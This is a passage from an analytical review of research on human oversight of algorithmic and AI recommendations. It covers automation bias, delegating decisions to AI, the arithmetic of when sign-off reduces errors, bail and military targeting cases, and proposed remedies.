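The index is hard to interpret. It measures how far people's answers were from reference answers that the paper says came from an unadvised group. Answers close to those of unadvised people would normally suggest independence from the advice, so the paper must have used the reference answers in a way it doesn't explain. The recommendations for each dilemma were also always the same, so the study can't give an influence score like those in the table above.

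When participants faced a human majority, 56% of their spoken answers differed from what they wrote on a private form, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave none. Many people evidently agreed with the group aloud without believing it. They had little need to do that for a machine, so any influence the AI had was probably on what they thought.

Repetition is more likely than the unusual content of the advice to explain why reasons mattered in this experiment and not in the other. People may accept one odd recommendation without comment but may start to doubt the system after a dozen, unless it gives reasons for them. In interviews, several participants who had heard only the AI's answers said that it must not have been trained enough. Unusual content can't by itself explain the difference, because most people reject pushing the stranger off the bridge,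 yet 77% of those who read ChatGPT's recommendation to sacrifice one person, given without reasons, endorsed it. Nobody has tested the repetition explanation. The ChatGPT experiment is much larger and has a clearer measure, so the evidence currently favours the view that advice can work without reasons, at least when it is given once.

### Delegation and the sense of responsibility

Someone who takes advice still has to choose. In the donation experiments by Hüholt and Szech, participants could avoid the choice by delegating it, and more of them did so when the delegate was an AI. They were told in the instructions that if they delegated, they would not face the decision and would never learn which charity received the money.

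People who delegated reported less responsibility, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. When the delegate was an AI, the difference was larger by 0.24 points for how much responsibility people wanted, 0.19 for how much they felt and 0.30 for their sense of moral duty. Hüholt and Szech leave open whether delegating reduces a person's sense of responsibility or people who already feel less responsible are more willing to delegate. People also seem more likely to delegate when they find the choice difficult. In the larger experiment, 41.0% of those who found it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy.

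In the smaller experiment, people explained their decisions in their own words. About 400 participants could delegate to an AI and about 400 to another participant. The reported percentages imply these approximate numbers:

| Reason for delegating | To an AI | To another participant |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would make a better decision | 30 | 1 |
| To hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |

The number of people who openly said they wanted to be rid of the responsibility was about the same whichever delegate they had. Most of the additional people who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, although they knew nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had not delegated, so it had no special moral expertise. Some people may have sincerely trusted it, but the answers also fit the self-justification that Hüholt and Szech suspect.

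When people can fully delegate a decision to a machine, its influence is 1 among those who delegate and 0 among those who don't, because people who keep the decision never see the machine's output. If 27.8% delegate, as they did to the AI in the larger experiment, its influence over the whole group is about 0.28. Advice reaches everyone, including people who would never hand over the decision. ChatGPT's influence in the bridge dilemma was higher than 0.28, and the AI's influence in Wolff's scenarios was lower. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an advisory role doesn't guarantee that a machine will have less influence than it would if people could delegate to it.

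Taking advice also seems to leave people's sense of responsibility more intact. Wolff found that advice reduced it only modestly, and only in the less serious scenarios. In the interviews for the AI-conformity study, one participant who had heard the AI's reasons admitted receiving "something of a hint" but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine." That feeling may be accurate if the advice helped the participant think. The same feeling could lead a doctor who changes his mind after reading HealthComp's recommendation to sincerely believe that he would have reached the same decision alone.

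A sign-off could combine the two situations: Dr. Jones would remain officially responsible for Jason's operation, but he could approve HealthComp's recommendation without examining the case. This would spare him the decision much as delegation does. Hüholt and Szech raise this concern about human oversight in general, because it depends on people being willing to engage critically with the machine. Their participants had no sign-off role, so the experiments show that some people want to avoid a hard moral choice, but not how many would do so by approving a recommendation they hadn't examined.

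## Whether human sign-off corrects the machine's errors

A person who signs off on a machine's recommendations helps only if they correct more errors than they add. How hard that is depends on the machine's error rate and the reviewer's care.

### The arithmetic of oversight

Suppose a machine errs at rate m. The human who reviews its recommendations corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct recommendations. Then

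final error rate = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f

The first term is the errors the human misses, and the second is the errors the human adds. If HealthComp is wrong in 10% of cases, and Dr. Jones corrects 30% of those errors but overturns 5% of the correct recommendations, the result is

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115

or 11.5%, which is worse than HealthComp alone. Dr. Jones is six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, so he has some ability to tell them apart. He still does harm on balance, because he sees nine right recommendations for every wrong one.

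Sign-off helps only when the final error rate is below m:

m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f < m

(1 − m)f < md

d / f > (1 − m) / m

The left side of the last line is how many times likelier the human is to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one. The right side depends only on the machine:

| Machine's error rate | d must exceed f by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
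| 1% | 99 |

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for human oversight to reduce errors. If HealthComp errs in 5% of cases and Dr. Jones wrongly overturns 5% of its correct recommendations, he has to catch 95% of its errors to keep the total from rising. If HealthComp errs in 1% of cases and he wrongly overturns 2% of its correct recommendations, the total rises even if he catches every error.

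Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, reviewers of a more accurate machine have to meet a higher standard and are less likely to meet it.

The formula also illustrates the earlier point that approval rates are a poor measure of the quality of oversight. In the first example, Dr. Jones approves 92.5% of recommendations, and 11.5% of decisions are wrong. A doctor who caught 75% of HealthComp's errors and never overturned a correct recommendation would also approve 92.5%, but only 2.5% of decisions would be wrong.

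Like the earlier error counts, the formula doesn't account for how serious each error is. It also assumes that each case has only two options, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. With more options, Dr. Jones could reject the wrong operation and choose another wrong one.

It also doesn't explain why some reviewers do better than others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, distinguishes two influences on judges' decisions. One is information that an algorithm's data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, which may reveal that a recommendation is wrong. The other is distraction, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner, which can lead judges to overturn recommendations that were right. In the formula, useful information raises d and distractions raise f.

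### Reviewers who know no more than the machine

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested reviewers who had no extra information. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, each with nine facts such as favourite subject and region. They read that estimates from a statistical model and from another person were both wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, then chose which to receive. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, and the other could adjust them.

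People who couldn't adjust the model's estimates chose to use it 66% of the time, and being able to adjust them raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their predictions (48 versus 41 on a scale of 0 to 100). But it made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't adjust the estimates (p = 0.04).

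Including a human thus raised acceptance but lowered accuracy in the same experiment. The loss of accuracy was small, though, and the task was a prediction rather than a moral choice. A bail decision involves predicting whether the defendant will flee, but it also requires judging how much risk justifies jailing them, and a test score can't measure whether that judgment was right.

The participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, even though the form already had the estimate filled in, so they were not approving them automatically. But they adjusted estimates with large errors less often, changing 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the others (p = 0.02). They also made smaller changes to the estimates with large errors. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

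That judgment is a little harsh. The model makes large errors when a student does unexpectedly well or badly, and the nine facts may not hint at that. A reviewer who leaves such an estimate alone isn't showing automation bias, because they had no way to notice the error. The comparison also depends on about five students, since everyone saw the same 20 profiles and the large errors were the worst quarter. It is safer to conclude that people with no additional information adjusted most of the estimates anyway, and on average made them slightly less accurate.

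Participants still wanted human monitors. When asked how often a human should stay in the loop for important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied errors that people could detect. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The answer depended on three visible features, including the shape of the tail. Cadets gave a first answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst that could be right or wrong, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 other young, university-educated people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

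The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which all the information needed for a correct answer was visible:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to a correct recommendation | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" to mean being misled by a machine's advice and "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting its good advice. By this measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, and about equally likely to reject good advice.

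A regression in the same paper gives much higher rates of automation bias, 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, mainly because it uses only the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. The percentages in the table appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. If the advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, the public's 143 errors come to 143 / 796 = 18.0% and the cadets' 20 errors to 20 / 258 = 7.8%, close to the regression's figures. The small remaining difference could come from the regression's adjustments for age, sex and other characteristics, and from missing answers. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a commander who wants to know what happens when the machine is wrong.

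The same correction casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, roughly 90% of people in both groups would have "rejected" correct advice, which is hard to believe. The figure is probably this high because the paper counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept their answer counts as averse. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so many of them would have had no reason to switch. The 45% is therefore probably a poor measure of how often people reject good advice.

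For a similar reason, these results can't supply values for d and f. The formula needs the share of final answers that were right when the advice was wrong, and the share that were wrong when the advice was right. The paper counts a wrong final answer as automation bias only if the person switched to it, so it leaves out people whose first answer was wrong and already matched the machine's wrong advice.

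Wrongly overruling a machine can be as deadly as wrongly following one. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### A bail judge who often disagreed

The best evidence from a real institution comes from the Dane County bail trial, which Imai and Jiang describe as the first field experiment of its kind. A judge there decided whether arrested people could go free on a signature or had to deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system based on age and criminal history, feeds into a recommendation for each case. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

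Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. In the cases without the recommendation on view, the judge's decision differed from it 30.1% of the time. Seeing it reduced the disagreement to 24.5%. The counts in the paper imply these rates of cash bail:

| The system recommended | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
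| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing a recommendation for cash bail raised its use by about 8 percentage points, and seeing one for release lowered it by about 3. The combined influence was roughly 0.12, similar to what Wolff found for AI advice on moral scenarios. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall rate of cash bail stayed at about 25%.

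Measuring whether the judge's decisions got better is harder. A release is a mistake if the person then misses a court date or commits a crime. Cash bail is a mistake if the person would have behaved well without it, and nobody can observe that. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the problem with a subtraction:

unnecessary bail = everyone who would behave if released on a signature − those released on a signature who did behave

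The first quantity is unknown, but because the researchers assigned cases at random, it should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they compare the two. They can therefore estimate how much the recommendations changed the error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

The recommendations made no reliable difference, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The system would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. It was harsher and would have imposed more unnecessary bail. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail order is judged at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary bail order is judged only 0.35 times as bad as one violent crime.

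The judge did about as well without the system's recommendations as with them. With them, the judge also seems to have done better than the system alone, at least for violent crime. A court could therefore truthfully report that its judge corrects more of the machine's errors than he or she adds, and still have no reason to use the machine. An institution that already has a competent decision-maker also needs to compare the assisted human with the human alone.

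The data were interim and came from one county. The same judge handled cases with and without the recommendations, and could have learned the system's patterns and applied them to all the cases, which would hide some of the system's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, on the same information and found that it was also harsher and less accurate than the judge, but it is now an old model.

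Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that elsewhere, too, risk assessments have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. They say judges in Dane County followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but the trial's counts give 75.5% for the cases in which the judge saw them. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing algorithm declined over time. They conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest that judges rely too heavily on these tools.

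Frequent overrides show that judges don't approve everything the algorithm recommends, but they don't show that the overrides are good. In the Virginia study, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, which suggests bias rather than better information. Another study in the review examined 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct. Both groups had facts that the algorithm lacked, but only the judges who outperformed it seem to have picked out the useful ones.

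Some officials override less often. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi classifies as high risk go on to reoffend, but a high-risk label can be reasonable even if most people who receive it never reoffend, and the 3.2% figure also covers low-risk prisoners. As with HealthComp's doctors, the high approval rate alone can't show whether the officials are careless.

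### Brief reviews of military targets

The most serious allegation of nominal oversight concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to the NZ Herald, estimates, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. It refers to reports that many operators came to trust the system so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

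At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 in

37,000 × 20 / 3,600 = 206 hours

or about five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, the same work would take more than 12,000 hours. Nobody should read the first figure as an estimate of what happened, since 20 seconds was the low end of the reports and being on the list didn't necessarily lead to an attack. It does show how much labour an army saves by reviewing quickly.

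Kahn and colleagues dispute the reports. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say operators probably had more than seconds to decide on a strike. They also say the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. According to *JUSTICE*, Israel's stated position is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

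These accounts conflict over how long the reviews took, but their other claims are compatible. Commanders could accept a low score, and operators could then quickly approve the names it added. A commander could also make every final decision and still reject almost none of the machine's errors. The choice of threshold may matter more than any single review, because a lower threshold adds names with less certain scores. In the formula, setting the threshold means choosing m. The commander who does this has a great deal of influence over who may be killed, but makes the choice without having looked at any particular person.

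The length of a review is only indirect evidence of whether the reviewer catches errors. A reviewer might notice within twenty seconds that a target is obviously the wrong person, but might miss a less obvious error even after an hour if they have only the data that produced the score. Settling the dispute would require a sample of targets that later proved to be wrong and a record of how many of them reviewers had rejected.

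The results of experiments on soldiers differ from the Lavender reports. *Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's output reduced the aversion. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and its findings suggest that people don't always take an AI's data into account.

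Neither result shows that soldiers would catch a machine's mistakes. Aversion makes people reject recommendations of every kind, so it raises both d and f. If a soldier rejects a tenth of recommendations at random, and the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the final error rate rises to 18%. The experiments also took place away from the pressure of war. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the personnel would have behaved differently if nobody had been watching.

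Armies buy these systems partly because they are under pressure to go faster. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore treats the scale and speed of attacks as a separate concern from how people respond to individual recommendations. If a system lets an army attack ten times as many targets and halves the error rate, the number of wrongly chosen targets still rises fivefold.

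### Measures to make review effective

Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's recommendation is an obvious remedy for automation bias. Patients liked this arrangement in the eye-clinic experiments, but they can't tell whether it improves decisions. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested its effect on decisions in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi.

In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI gave its own assessment, which contradicted the testimony in the last case. Half of the participants gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The others did these steps in the opposite order. The table gives the share who were right in the case where the AI was wrong:

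| Step | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong assessment judged much better. Once they saw it, they lost most of that advantage, and the remaining 9-point gap could be due to chance. Of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly on their own, at least 17 abandoned the right answer.

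Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up fully agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure, so counting only full agreement with the AI would have missed most of the harm.

The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern. People's own judgments were less accurate when they saw wrong advice before judging. When the participants responded to the AI directly, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. The participants were not officials, but the errors should have been easy to spot because the testimony pointed clearly to one verdict.

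Other tests give more support to having people judge before they see the machine's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one in which people picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who decided first were less likely to follow a wrong AI, though they still followed it sometimes. In another, on the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Judging first probably helps in some tasks, but an institution can't count on people to keep a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice.

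One way to protect the first judgment is to record it and not let the same person revise it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should examine any disagreement. The arithmetic of this is fairly encouraging. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the human in 20%, each case has two options, and their errors are unrelated. Then

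both wrong: 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

they disagree: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%

The third person reviews only the 26% of cases where the first two judgments differ, so the 2% where both are wrong go uncorrected. If that person settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 2% + 0.20 × 26% = 7.2%, compared with 10% for the machine alone. To improve on the machine, the third person has to settle more than about 69% of disagreements correctly.

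Taking a second look whenever the judge and the system disagree would add work. In Dane County, they disagreed in 30.1% of the cases decided without the recommendation, so almost a third of hearings would need a second look. The calculation is also optimistic, because humans and machines often go wrong for the same reason, such as a mistake in the file, and then nobody notices the error.

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy, and the cadets' results are consistent with it. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, respectively. A reviewer who responds to evidence of reliability has a better chance of rejecting the recommendations that are wrong.

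But the comparison between cadets and the public wasn't randomized. The cadets did much better in the practice rounds (77% against 52%), knew more about AI and took part three years later. The regression adjusted for several of these differences and still found less automation bias among cadets, but it can't separate the effect of training from the kind of person West Point admits. The cadets also gave an answer before seeing any advice, so their low error rates don't show how they would do if the machine's answer came first. A convincing test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of officers, then give everyone in the group the same mix of right and wrong recommendations.

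Another proposal is to show the reviewer opposing recommendations, so that no single answer looks like the default. The evidence for this is indirect. In the robot experiment described earlier, cadets who moved towards one recommendation mostly moved back after hearing the opposite one, and Watamura's mock jurors gave about equal weight to a judge and an AI who disagreed. Opposing advice can evidently reduce the influence of a single recommendation. This should help when the machine's first recommendation is wrong, but when it is right, the reviewer also receives an argument for the wrong answer. Both d and f may therefore rise, and if the machine is right 90% of the time, d has to rise by more than nine times as much as f for total errors to fall. There seem to be no direct tests of the effect on errors.

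Institutions could also withhold the advice in most cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that a judge should see the bail recommendation only when a defendant's risk scores were high and the system had flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

The broadest alternative shifts the burden of proof to the institution. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies and argues that they lend legitimacy to faulty systems by relying on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. This fits the finding that an overseer made an error-prone program seem more legitimate. The paper proposes that agencies show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of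 human oversight, and then submit both claims to public review. US policy still seems to favour the simpler safeguard of keeping a human in the loop, which Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes as quickly becoming the default answer for AI in government.

An agency required to produce such evidence could mix cases with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work, including some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and estimate d and f from the reviewers' responses. With a machine that errs 10% of the time, a court would need many test cases to learn whether its judges clear the ninefold threshold, and it would have to make sure that no test recommendation affected a real defendant.
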